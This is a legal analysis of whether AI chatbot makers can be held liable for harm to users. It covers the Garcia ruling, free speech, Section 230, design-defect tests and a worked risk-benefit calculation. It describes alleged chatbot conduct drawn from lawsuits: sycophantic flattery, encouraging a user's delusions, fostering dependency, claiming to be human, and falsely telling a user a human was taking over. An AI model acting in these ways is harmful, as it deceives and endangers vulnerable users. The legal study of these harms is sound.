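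Lawyers disagree about how much *Garcia* settled. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practitioners, treats the ruling as confirmation that courts are extending a design-centered approach from social media to AI systems. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open. The Mondaq article understates what Conway held, but the Chambers guide infers a trend from one trial judge's early decision, which other courts are free to reject.

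The Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement by lawyers on Garcia's side, described the core issue as whether the language model is a defective product. Conway's holding was about the app, and app features such as an age check or a reporting button are not part of the model. A claimant who complains only about the model's replies therefore has less support from *Garcia* than the statement suggests.

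The court in *K.G.M.* refused to apply product liability, but a jury still found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026. Garcia's negligence claim also survived. Conway relied on Florida's general rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk of harm to others, and can control it, has to take precautions. She was not persuaded that the company's control over its app created the kind of duty that a hospital owes a patient in its custody.

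Conway dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, the one that sounds most like a complaint about abuse. It covers extreme and outrageous conduct that causes severe distress. Conway wrote that in Florida this typically requires offensive physical contact, and Setzer's only contact with the characters was through a screen. She added that any such conduct was aimed at Setzer and that his mother, who brought the suit, was not present. A user who sued personally would avoid the second problem but not the first. So in Florida, at least, someone hurt by an abusive chatbot may need a product or negligence claim.

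### Ideas in a book

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that strict product liability applies to a book's paper and binding but not to the ideas in it. Two people had picked and eaten wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher and lost. The judges worried that people would hesitate to share what they know if they had to pay for every mistake, however careful they had been.

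The injured readers pointed to earlier rulings that treated aeronautical charts as products. The court answered that a chart is a technical tool, more like a compass than a book about how to use one, and suggested that software that fails to do what its designers intended might also count as a product. Both sides in a chatbot case can use this reasoning. A chatbot that explains which mushrooms are safe provides the same kind of information as the encyclopedia, but it is also software, and a companion chatbot that keeps insulting someone who has reported depression is probably not doing what its makers intended.

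Another difference between *Winter* and the chatbot cases helps claimants. Putnam had neither written nor edited the book, and the court held that it had no duty to check an author's facts, which defeated the negligence claim too. A chatbot company has no outside author to blame, because its own model generated the reply.

Conway cited other cases that applied the same rule to video games, films and *Dungeons & Dragons*. In most of them, someone had allegedly imitated violence in a story, and the courts separated the cassette or disc, which was a product, from its content. That separation is harder with a chatbot because the company's design choices, such as having a character say "Uhm" or claim to be human, reach the user as words.

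The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, published a critique of the ruling that makes this objection. The critique argues that the case depends on whether a chatbot's words caused harm, however Garcia's lawyers framed the suit. The objection is strong against Conway's statement that the design defects made the conversations possible, because every message results from some design choice. If that were enough to make a claim about design, hardly any claim would count as one about ideas.

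It is weaker against her individual examples. An age check would have kept a 14-year-old out of an adult app no matter what its characters said. A useful test is whether the claimant can describe the missing feature without mentioning any particular message. "The app should have checked his age" passes, and "the character should not have told him to come home" fails. "The app should have left the role play when a user reported a crisis" falls in between, because it refers to what the user said and requires a change in the reply but does not depend on the views the chatbot expressed.

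### A different reply every time

Google has raised a newer version of the argument in *Gavalas v. Google*. A father filed the suit in a California federal court in March 2026 over his son's suicide, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*. Google argued in a motion to dismiss dated 15 May that product liability is not suited to a chatbot's dynamic outputs, as Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reported.

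One argument against applying product liability is that a chatbot composes each reply for one conversation and may never write it again. A jury therefore has no standard reply to inspect, as it could inspect a ladder identical to the one a claimant fell from. This argument is strongest against a claim over a single strange sentence. It is weaker when the claimant can show a pattern, because the company decides how the model produces its replies and experts can measure the results. In the invented replay, the app's model demeaned the depressed user in 62% of runs and another model did so in 9%. These figures allow a comparison of the two designs even if no sentence appears twice.

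No decision on Google's motion appears to have been published by early December 2026. OpenAI made a similar argument in October, when it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the Florida State University shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company argued that ChatGPT "can't be considered a product, much less a defective one," and that chatbots are not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime.

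California's state courts may give the most influential answer, because so many of the ChatGPT cases are there. A San Francisco court coordinated the first twelve in February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). When Mondaq's article appeared, the court in *Raine*, one of the best known of these cases, had not yet decided whether OpenAI owed a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused the death.

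In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role when a man killed his mother and himself. He was deciding whether the suit should wait for related cases in state court, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), so the ruling did not settle whether ChatGPT is a product.

### The company behind the model

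Google told Conway that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. Under Florida law, however, a company that supplies a part can be liable for the finished product if the part itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the company took a substantial role in fitting the part into the product and this made the product defective.

Conway found Garcia's allegations about Google sufficient. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was "invented and initially built at Google," that Google had contributed intellectual property, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips and cloud services. The alleged defect was the model's humanlike manner, which led Setzer to read too much into its words. Conway said it would not have been enough if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. She also contrasted Garcia's allegations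 with an earlier case, in which designing car seats together with a carmaker did not by itself count as a substantial role in building the car.

Conway also let Garcia pursue a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. That claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, not just carelessness about warning signs. To show this knowledge, Garcia relied on Google's internal research into LaMDA's dangers. Conway also noted that Google had tailored its cloud services to Character Technologies' needs, unlike a website that treats all its users alike.

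The supplier in the invented case licensed its model directly to the app company, so it could hardly deny supplying a component. The user would argue that the model itself was defective because, even without the app company's additions, it demeaned a depressed person in 15% of the runs. Whether the supplier also had a substantial role in building the app would depend on further facts, such as whether its engineers helped write the persona or connect the memory.

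### Whether the output is protected speech

Character Technologies' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred every claim. A chatbot is not a person and has no constitutional rights, so the company relied on its users' right to receive speech. Conway accepted that the company could assert that right on their behalf. Sellers can often defend their customers' rights, as a beer vendor once did by challenging a law that let young women but not young men buy weak beer.

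The company still had to show that a chatbot's output is speech. It compared its characters to people on social media and to the computer-controlled characters in video games, which the Supreme Court protected in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Conway asked how they were alike. Games had won protection because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music. Conway thought the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are speech.

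Conway took guidance from Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media platforms removing posts. Barrett wrote that an algorithm may carry out people's decision to exclude a message, which is an expressive choice. But if a platform's owners have an AI tool determine which posts are "hateful" and remove them, it is less clear that any human has made such a choice. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the work of that AI tool. She wrote that, at this stage of the case, she was "not prepared to hold" that the output is speech, which is weaker than holding that it is not speech.

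AEI's critique calls the judge's use of Barrett's opinion puzzling because the opinion was speculative and no other justice joined it, while a majority of the Court joined the opinion in *Brown*. FIRE, a free-speech group, wanted an appeals court to hear the issue immediately. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that delay would discourage protected expression and that early decisions about a new technology often shape later law.

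The comparison with games is convincing for a persona like the jealous queen, because a person invented her and users who talk to her want a story. It is less convincing for an insult that appears after a user has left the story and reported depression, because nobody at the company chose to say it. A court might still protect that insult based on the listener's rights. Conway herself quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that the First Amendment is written in terms of "speech," not speakers.

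Some claims would survive even if a court treated the output as speech, because the law has always allowed suits over certain statements, such as false ones that damage a reputation. Claims Journal (2026) reported that in July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck pursue a defamation suit over false accusations that Google's Bard chatbot allegedly made up. Starbuck does not have to show that Bard is a product. A duty to check ages would also be easier to defend than a duty to avoid certain subjects, because courts are usually more tolerant of rules that do not depend on the content of the speech.

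For this reason, claimants often describe the company's behavior as conduct. In October 2026, a widow suing over the Florida State shooting told the court that OpenAI "can't hide behind the First Amendment to shield its conduct," in the words of Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The label helps her only if she can identify conduct other than the chatbot's replies, such as a failure to act on warning signs.

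### How Garcia ended

The parties in *Garcia* announced a settlement on 7 January 2026. The court dismissed the case but gave them 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Moen's account of the docket puts the final dismissal on 15 October 2026, "with prejudice," meaning Garcia cannot bring the same claims again. The settlement terms are not on the docket. Three other family suits against the company ended the same way that month.

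Because Conway ruled only on the pleadings, no court decided whether Character.AI was defective, whether it caused Setzer's death or how much his own messages contributed. Both sides would have introduced evidence on those points later. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, notes, for example, that Conway could not consider any evidence of what Google did to correct LaMDA's problems after refusing to release the model in 2021. Such evidence might have weakened the claim that Google knew it was helping to distribute a defective product.

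### Who supplied the words

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, when the usual problem was a user posting something defamatory on a message board. The statute bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that another "information content provider" supplied. A content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. One post can therefore have two content providers, and a service that helped develop it loses this protection even if a user started it.

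Courts ask whether the service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. They don't read "in part" literally, because every website helps its users post by giving them a box to type in, and a literal reading would leave very little of the shield. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), about a website that matched people looking for roommates. The site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it used the answers to sort the listings. The Ninth Circuit held that the site had helped develop allegedly discriminatory content. But the site kept its shield for an open comments box, where users wrote whatever they liked.

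When a user types "say something cruel," the model writes the cruel sentence. If that sentence makes the exchange harmful, the company that runs the model looks at least partly like a content provider. The company can argue that the model learned from other people's writing and acted as a neutral tool for the user. That argument seems weak when the model's response contains an insult that appears nowhere in the user's messages. In a nonbinding remark at a 2023 Supreme Court argument, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-written text goes beyond sorting other people's content and would not be protected.

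In *Bouck*, a recent decision, a court allowed claims to proceed on the theory that a social media platform can become a "creator" of unlawful content through its generative AI tools. *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), the law firm Katten's publication on advertising law, cautions that the court had made no findings of fact, that the decision doesn't bind other courts, and that the Ninth Circuit may never affirm it.

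Claimants can also avoid Section 230 by arguing that their claim does not treat the company as a publisher. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued the maker of Snapchat after their sons died in a high-speed car crash. The app had a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video, and the parents alleged that many users believed the app would reward them for passing 100 miles per hour. The Ninth Circuit let the suit proceed because the parents accused Snap of designing an unsafe product. Snap could have removed the filter without changing anything its users posted.

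*Lemmon* fits claims about age checks, session limits or the way an app saves memories. It fits less well when the harm comes from the meaning of a reply, because the speed filter in that case was dangerous whether or not anyone read the message. The claimant would then do better to argue that the company's own model wrote the words.

Each side has to keep its arguments consistent. A company that calls a reply its own creative expression to gain First Amendment protection will have trouble calling it the user's content under Section 230. The company can mostly avoid this problem by relying on users' right to receive speech, as Character Technologies did. If a claimant stresses that the company wrote the reply, the company can answer that the suit is about expression, not design. The claimant can respond that the reply is evidence of a defect in the system that produced it.

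### Three hard cases

Suppose a user writes an insult and tells the chatbot to repeat it every evening. The company's Section 230 defense is at its strongest here because the user supplied every word, and a notes app with a reminder could have done the same. The user might still complain that the chatbot kept repeating the line after the user reported depression. The company would answer that deciding whether to keep showing a user's words is what a publisher does. A court could well agree, unless the app did more with the line, such as rewording it or bringing it into unrelated conversations.

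When the model generates the insult itself, Section 230 gives the company little protection because no one else wrote it. The company's better argument is that the claim targets expression. Under Conway's approach, the claim could proceed to the extent that it concerned a missing safeguard or a persona setting that overrode one. A judge who shared AEI's view would probably dismiss it. The claim is stronger if a replay shows that the app often produces similar insults in response to ordinary messages.

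A persona written by a third party divides the authorship further. If a stranger publishes a character with instructions to belittle whoever talks to it, those instructions are the stranger's content, and a claim that the company should have taken the character down faces a Section 230 defense. But the user sees only the replies that the company's model wrote from those instructions, and Garcia's allegation about custom characters, if true of this app, would make the company's programming the larger influence. Investigators can test this by giving the same persona to another model. If that model plays a gruff character who stops when the user is in distress, while the company's model becomes steadily crueler, the company has contributed to the abuse itself. If both models simply do what the stranger wrote, the company has a better case for Section 230 protection.

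The user in the invented case should therefore choose carefully which facts to base the complaint on. A jury would remember the statement that nobody else wants the user, but a claim based on that statement alone invites the objection that the claim is about ideas. It would be safer to begin with the message in which the user stepped outside the role play, and to allege that the app had no working means of responding to it.

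## Testing the design for a defect

A claimant who persuades the judge that a chatbot is a product still has to show that its design is defective. American courts use two main tests. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than its ordinary users would expect. Under the risk-utility test, which California courts call risk-benefit, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The argument there is usually about whether the maker could have built a safer version. The consumer expectations test is simpler for claimants to use, but it fits only a few of the ways a chatbot can turn abusive.

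### What ordinary users expect

California's two tests for a design defect come from *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), a state Supreme Court case about a construction accident. Ray Barker was using a high-lift loader on sloping ground when his load of lumber seemed to tip. He jumped clear, and a falling piece hit him. Barker argued that the loader should have had stabilizing arms, a roll bar and seat belts. The maker blamed his inexperience and said he had misused the machine on steep terrain. A jury sided with the maker, but the Supreme Court reversed, partly because the trial judge had told the jurors to consider only the loader's "intended use." The court held that makers are also responsible for uses they should reasonably foresee, and that a design is defective if the product fails "to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect."

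In *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994), the Supreme Court of California narrowed the consumer expectations test. Terri Soule badly injured her ankles in a collision and blamed her Camaro's front wheel, which had broken loose and crushed the floor. The court reasoned that ordinary drivers do not know how a wheel bracket should hold up in a crash at a particular speed and angle, so the jurors should have weighed the design's risks and benefits. It reserved the consumer expectations test for failures that people can judge from everyday experience, such as a car that explodes while idling at a stoplight. In those cases the maker may not defend the design with expert evidence about its merits.

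The California Court of Appeal's *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) upheld the dismissal of a suit that relied on the consumer expectations test alone. Mallory Harcourt had left the key in her new Tesla with a door open, and her two-year-old climbed in, put the car in gear and drove it into her. The judges doubted that ordinary buyers share any assumption about how a car should guard against toddlers, and they noted that this car was unusual. Harcourt's surprise at the accident was not enough, since almost every injury surprises its victim. The judges also listed earlier decisions in which courts had refused to apply the test to a rare drug side effect and to idiosyncratic allergic reactions.

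A chatbot company can use every part of that reasoning. Its product is new and complicated, and a mental health crisis after months of personalized conversation resembles a rare side effect more than an exploding car. *Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, Tech Justice Law's complaint over Michael Lines's suicide attempt, alleges that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to encourage delusions during a crisis. That is probably true, but Harcourt could make a similar claim about toddlers and cars.

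However, expectations develop as a technology spreads. By 1995, a California appeals court considered airbags common enough for jurors to know what to expect of them. Lines's lawyers cite a news report that ChatGPT's app reached a billion monthly users in June 2026. Many of those users could say what should happen when a person stops pretending and says they are depressed, even though few could say how a model should weigh forty earlier messages against the latest one.

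The 19-year-old in the invented case could therefore use the consumer expectations test for that one moment. That test would be a poor fit for the slow change over four months, which jurors could hardly judge without experts. The user should also plead the risk-utility test. Harcourt dropped the risk-utility test before trial and lost, even though the trial judge said she "may be right" that the car was defective.

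### Weighing danger against benefit

The risk-utility test suits a system that behaves differently for each user, because jurors can consider how often the design leads to harm across all of them. In *Barker*, the court listed five factors for jurors to weigh:

- how serious the danger is
- how likely it is
- whether a safer design is technically feasible
- what the safer design would cost
- what it would take away from the product and its users

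Jurors apply these factors with hindsight, so a company that took reasonable care can still lose. The court held that once the claimant has linked the injury to the design, the company bears the burden of proof, because it has most of the technical evidence.

In states that follow section 2(b) of the 1998 Restatement, the claimant carries that burden and must prove a reasonable alternative design. *Alternative approaches to alternative design* (Purvis, 2014) calls this requirement the most notable and controversial part of the Restatement's work on products. Consumer expectations remain a factor under section 2(b) but are no longer a separate test, according to FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions*.

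Henderson and Twerski, the two law professors who drafted the section, defended it in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*. They argue that most American courts already required an alternative design and that consumer expectations are unworkable as a standalone test. In *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, Clune (2024) responds that the requirement brings back the burdens of a negligence suit, which strict liability was supposed to remove. By Clune's count, sixteen jurisdictions combine the risk-utility test with a firm alternative-design requirement, several others require an alternative in some form, and seven states keep the older consumer expectations test. Clune groups Florida, where *Garcia* arose, with California, based on a 2020 decision by an intermediate appeals court.

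Clune's objection is especially strong for chatbots. A mechanical engineer can test an alternative design by buying a second loader and bolting stabilizing arms onto it, but an outside expert usually can't add a safeguard to a company's chatbot and run it on a million conversations. A claimant who has to prove an alternative design therefore depends on what the court orders the company to hand over.

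### One bad reply and a bad design

A single cruel reply does not make a design defective. Nor is it a manufacturing defect, which is a flaw in one copy, because ChatGPT's users share the same model. A claimant could argue otherwise on the ground that the company presumably intended a kinder reply. That argument would help the claimant if it succeeded, because the company could not then excuse the reply by pointing to the benefits of its design. Lines's lawyers leave room for it by calling the GPT-4o "model or unit" defective. But the company chose a system that picks its words partly at random, so occasional bad replies are a product of the design, and the useful evidence is how often they occur. In the invented replay, the app demeaned the depressed user in 62% of runs. If the figure had been one in a million, the claimant would have little to complain about.

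More fundamentally, an article in the National Law Review suggests that the usual arguments about alternative designs may not fit if no particular piece of programming produced an insult. In a conventional program, an engineer can find the line of code behind a mistake and write a better one. But the article quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that nobody knows at a precise level why a generative model chooses certain words over others.

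Jurors can compare how often the harm occurs with and without a safeguard, much as a drug trial can show that a medicine works before anyone understands why. They do not need an explanation of every word the model produced, though the lack of one is a real difficulty for anyone who wants to retrain it. Besides, an age check, a memory store and a session timer are ordinary software that people write line by line. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, similarly propose that courts treat an AI system's safety architecture as evidence of the care its makers took. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, opposes most new technology-specific statutes and argues that long-standing general law, including tort law, can already handle AI.

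### The choices that plaintiffs attack

The suits mostly criticize the same six design choices. As Mondaq notes, courts have not yet adopted a general theory of what makes a chatbot defective, so the strength of each criticism depends on the alternative design, the evidence that it works, and how much it would burden other users.

The alternative to sycophantic training is to give users' approval less weight and hold back any model that fails a test for flattery. OpenAI showed that a less flattering version was feasible when it withdrew its April 2025 update within days. This helps Lines less than some other plaintiffs. His crisis came in March 2025, before that update, so he has to show that the earlier version was already too agreeable. Reducing flattery would have a modest downside for other users. Most people gain from a chatbot that tells them when they are wrong, but the people who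 tried the update before release seemed to like it.

When the app saves notes from fiction to its memory, it could label them as fiction, delete them after a while and keep them out of conversations about the user's real life. It could also carry reports of distress forward, as OpenAI's safety summaries now do. The best available evidence for this comes from OpenAI's tests, which showed more safe responses after that change, though the company ran them itself. Users would lose some continuity in their stories, and the app's maker would hold a larger number of sensitive notes about their mental health.

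Deciding how the app should use those notes is also difficult. Lines alleges that ChatGPT knew of his bipolar disorder and used what he disclosed to create intimacy. His lawyers also allege that the product denied him equal access because of his disability. An app that shut out everyone who mentioned a diagnosis would be open to the same complaint, so the safer alternative is to respond to signs of a crisis rather than to the diagnosis.

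Human-like affection is easy to reduce in a general assistant. Lines alleges that ChatGPT called him "bestie" and promised to be with him "forever and always." A model can be friendly without claiming to have feelings or making promises it cannot keep. On 30 October 2025, shortly after OpenAI announced changes to how ChatGPT handled distress, Lines asked it to speak as God again. This time it offered to stay with him but said it could not impersonate a divine being. The exchange shows that the product could refuse, though a single exchange proves little about the changes.

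Affection is much harder to remove from a companion app, because people pay for it. A model jury charge from the New Jersey Courts describes a defense for companies when every practical way of preventing the harm would have seriously weakened what the product is meant to do. Preventing a companion from ever expressing fondness would probably weaken it that much, but preventing it from telling users to avoid their friends probably would not.

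Prompts to keep talking are the questions and offers at the end of a chatbot's replies. According to Lines's complaint, after he described his religious delusions, ChatGPT asked what he felt he was "being called to do next". The app could leave out such questions when a user shows signs of a crisis, suggest a break after a long session or end the session. The evidence for these changes is mostly indirect and rests on OpenAI's admission that its safeguards weaken in long conversations. A blanket ban on follow-up questions would be a mistake, because asking one may be the only way to learn that someone is in danger.

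Weak age checks matter mainly in suits over children, such as the one Tech Justice Law announced in October 2026 over a 15-year-old's death. Stronger checks would not protect the 19-year-old in the invented case. A company could verify ages before allowing sexual or violent role play. At a minimum, it could act when a user says they are a minor, and some Replika reviewers said that app failed to do so. A check at sign-up may not stop a determined teenager with a parent's account, and it requires millions of adults to hand over identity documents or photographs of their faces.

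The last choice matters most in the invented case. When a user in a role play discloses real distress, the app could drop the persona, ask whether the user is safe and offer help. It could also end the conversation. Lines's lawyers argue that OpenAI had already built such a stop. They say ChatGPT cut off requests for copyrighted text but kept talking to users at risk of suicide. The parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died in 2025, make a similar argument, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). They also allege that ChatGPT told their son it was handing the conversation to a human but then carried on.

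The comparison with copyright is good evidence that OpenAI could end a conversation, but weaker evidence that it could recognize when to do so. Software can detect copyrighted text by matching it against a known book, but it has to infer distress from context, and in role play a character may talk about despair while the user is well. Ending the conversation can also leave a frightened person alone. In *Barker*, the maker's experts made a similar argument against seat belts, saying they would keep an operator from escaping. A chatbot that steps out of character instead mostly avoids this problem because it keeps answering the user.

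### Using a company's later improvements

Chatbot companies change their products constantly, and a later version often looks like a ready-made alternative design. But under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant may not use an improvement made after the injury to prove negligence, a design defect or the need for a warning. Without this limit, companies might delay repairs to avoid creating evidence against themselves. The claimant may still use the improvement to prove that a safer design was feasible, but only if the company disputes that.

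California's rule is narrower because the state's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that it does not apply to strict liability. Jurors in the San Francisco cases could therefore consider OpenAI's later changes when deciding whether ChatGPT was defective, but would have to ignore them when deciding whether the company was negligent, which probably few people can do.

Neither rule covers changes the company made before the claimant's injury. When a company adds a safeguard after the first users are harmed, someone injured a month later can offer it as ordinary evidence, particularly if the company had not yet given it to everyone. The alleged copyright stop is useful to plaintiffs for the same reason, if it existed when they were hurt.

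Even when jurors hear about a later improvement, its date matters. Lines's lawyers say the October 2025 changes show that OpenAI could have prevented his delusions "all along." But AI changes a lot in seven months, and a technique that worked in October may not have been available in March. OpenAI would have to explain what it had learned in between. If it simply hadn't tried earlier, the claimant's argument would be much stronger.

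Figures in company announcements can also be misread. According to Tech Justice Law, OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a ChatGPT model had behaved as desired in only 27% of a set of challenging mental health conversations. Lines's lawyers infer from this that GPT-4o probably answered badly in about 73% of critical conversations. The inference is weak because, by the lawyers' own account, the result came from models released after Lines's suicide attempt. Performance on difficult test cases also does not show how a model performs in an average crisis.

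### A worked calculation

The likelihood of harm is the hardest of the *Barker* factors to measure. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Lines's lawyers calculate that this is about 800,000 people a week, but 0.07% of the 800 million users they cite is 560,000. Both figures include people whom ChatGPT made worse, people who were already ill when they opened it, and perhaps some whom it helped.

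Suppose, using invented figures, that a companion app has a million users and that 40 of them a year suffer serious injuries the chatbot helped cause. At an average loss of $500,000, those injuries total $20 million a year. The company could add a check that looks for real distress in each message and makes the chatbot drop its persona. Building and running the check would cost $3 million a year. It would also interrupt 100,000 users who are in no danger and who would each pay $40 a year to avoid the interruptions. That adds $4 million, bringing the full cost to $7 million a year.

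If the check prevents half of the injuries, it saves $10 million, and a design without it is defective. If it prevents a quarter, it saves $5 million, and the company can reasonably leave it out. The savings equal the cost of the check at 35%, or 14 of the 40 injuries. This test is close to Judge Learned Hand's formula for negligence, under which a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent.

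The two sides will therefore dispute how well the check works. Most evaluations count bad replies, not injuries. Suppose a test shows that the check halves demeaning replies to distressed users, but only 60% of the injuries depend on such replies. The check then prevents 30% of the injuries and saves $6 million, which is less than it costs. A claimant or company that cites the 50% figure as the reduction in injuries overstates the check's benefit.

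The burden of proof can decide a case when the evidence is this close. If the experts' estimates range from 25% to 50% and the jurors cannot choose among them, a California company loses because it has not proved that the benefits of omitting the check outweigh the risks. Texas requires the claimant to prove a reasonable alternative design, so the same evidence would favor the company there.

The dollar value placed on the interruptions matters just as much. The table holds the running cost at $3 million and varies only how much each of the 100,000 users would pay to avoid being interrupted.

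| Value lost per interrupted user | Total cost of the check | If it prevents half of the injuries ($10 million saved) | If it prevents a quarter ($5 million saved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 a year | $4 million | Defective without it | Defective without it |
| $40 a year | $7 million | Defective without it | Not defective |
| $80 a year | $11 million | Not defective | Not defective |

Nobody knows the right number for the first column. Users surveyed about what they would pay for a feature they enjoy tend to exaggerate when they know a court may remove it. Subscription cancellations are better evidence, although they miss users who are annoyed but stay. Whose enjoyment should count is also disputed. A claimant can argue that a user who has become dependent on a cruel or flattering companion may value what is hurting them. The company will reply that courts do not usually second-guess what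 adults enjoy, which is a fair point for the great majority of those users.

The value of an injury is just as open to argument. At $1,000,000 each, the amount the hypothetical user lost, the 40 injuries cost $40 million. Preventing a quarter of them would save $10 million, so the check would be worth adding at the middle price too.

A larger disagreement is over which risks and benefits to count. Clune notes that some courts compare a product's total risks and benefits, while others compare only the additional costs and benefits of the missing safety feature. A company would much prefer the first approach, because a popular chatbot's benefits to all its users could easily exceed $20 million. But that approach would excuse almost any missing safeguard in a useful product. The calculation here uses the narrower comparison, which also fits the Restatement's focus on an alternative design.

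### What a warning can do

Plaintiffs usually add a claim for failure to warn, which can succeed even if the design is acceptable. A California company must warn of dangers it knew about or that the scientific knowledge of the time would have revealed. Lines's lawyers say OpenAI should have warned of psychological dependency, harmful content, the limits of its safety features and special dangers to vulnerable people. They argue that these warnings would have made him more skeptical and prompted his family and friends to watch his use.

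A useful warning for the app in the invented case would have to be more specific than "AI can make mistakes." It might say that the chatbot tends to go along with whatever the user writes, that it may carry requests from a story into later conversations, and that its safeguards can fail after many messages. It could also tell users to stop using the chatbot if they feel worse afterward or have begun avoiding other people.

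Even a good warning would probably do little against abuse that develops gradually. The user reads it on the first day, when the chatbot is pleasant and the danger seems remote. By the fourth month the replies are much harsher, but each is only slightly worse than the last, so there is no obvious moment to recall the warning. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, users who knew about sycophancy still fell into false beliefs, though less often.

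The people at greatest risk may also be the least able to use a warning. Lines already had the doubt that a warning is meant to produce, and he alleges that ChatGPT talked him out of it. A notice on the sign-up page would have had to outweigh the chatbot's immediate answers to his doubts.

Other people's warnings can fail for simpler reasons. Harcourt's Tesla had an optional PIN that would have stopped her son from driving it, and she testified that she would have turned it on if she had known about it. She had not read the manual. A company that relies on a safety setting deep in a menu should expect that many users won't read the manual either.

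A warning works better when the app gives it at the right time, such as after three hours of continuous role play or when a user mentions self-harm. But a company that times warnings this way has built a system that detects danger and changes the conversation, so the dispute is again about design. Under the Restatement, a warning is not a substitute for a safer design that the company could reasonably have adopted.

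### The case for the company

Defendants can reasonably respond that many adults enjoy dark fiction, and that a "possessive partner" who is never possessive is useless to them. Novelists use chatbots to write cruel characters, and other users may role-play to rehearse leaving an abusive relationship. A filter that cannot tell these users from someone in trouble treats them all as if they need help.

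Suicidal conversations are rare enough that even an accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 1.2 million people out of 800 million. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would correctly identify about 1.1 million people and wrongly flag about 8 million, so roughly seven of every eight warnings would be false. A detector that flagged people less readily would raise fewer false alarms but miss more of those in danger.

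The strength of this objection depends on what the company does after it flags a user. Locking 8 million accounts by mistake would be indefensible, but asking 8 million people whether they are all right, and returning to the story when they say yes, would take each of them a few seconds. The company can reserve stronger measures for users who confirm that they are in trouble. The user in the invented case would have been easy to detect because they stepped outside the role play and said so.

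An adult's choice of dark fiction doesn't determine whether the design is safe. A safeguard that starts when the user reports real distress doesn't affect the fiction before then. California courts also don't excuse a danger just because the buyer could see it. In *Barker*, the court recalled an earlier decision that a lawn mower with an unguarded hole could be defective even though the hole was in plain view. The user could likewise see that the persona was possessive, but couldn't tell from the menu that it would continue through a crisis.

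The company's last argument, that no design removes all harm, is correct, and the court in *Barker* said it did not want to make manufacturers insure every injury their products cause. But the claimant only has to show that the design left too much preventable danger. In the invented replay, another model still demeaned the depressed user in 9% of runs, but that was 53 percentage points lower than the rate for the company's model. The company cannot fairly call that difference unavoidable, although it can still argue that this user would have ended up in the hospital anyway.

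## Judging whether the user misused the chatbot

A company can escape liability for a defective design by proving that the user misused the product. Lawyers use "misuse" to describe several kinds of conduct, some of which provide no defense.

### Unintended use, misuse, modification and assumption of risk

Unintended use is any use the maker did not have in mind, such as standing on a kitchen chair or confiding in an app sold as a homework helper. California's Supreme Court held in *Barker* that unintended use alone does not excuse the maker.

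Foreseeable misuse is use that the maker did not intend but should have expected and designed for. Whether a use was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly one describes it. In *Moran v. Fabergé* (1975), a teenager poured cologne onto a lit candle to scent it, and the flames burned a friend. Maryland's highest court restored the jury's award because Fabergé could foresee cologne coming near a flame, even though it could hardly have predicted this particular accident. A chatbot company will describe a user's conduct in detail, as four months of escalating cruelty with one invented partner, while the user will call it role play that became too intense.

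Under comment h to section 402A of the older Restatement, sellers are not liable for injuries from abnormal handling or consumption, such as when a person knocks a bottle against a radiator to remove the cap or a child gets sick from eating too much candy. A companion app's maker could compare someone who talks to its chatbot for six hours a night to that child. But under the same comment, a seller may have to warn about a particular use if it has reason to expect danger from that use, and a company that designs a chatbot for continuing conversation has reason to expect that some users will talk to it for a long time.

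Modification changes the product itself. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-molding machine, and the machine crushed a worker's hand. New York's highest court rejected the claim against the manufacturer because manufacturers do not have to build safety features that nobody can get around. But in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), the same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn customers against removing a guard.

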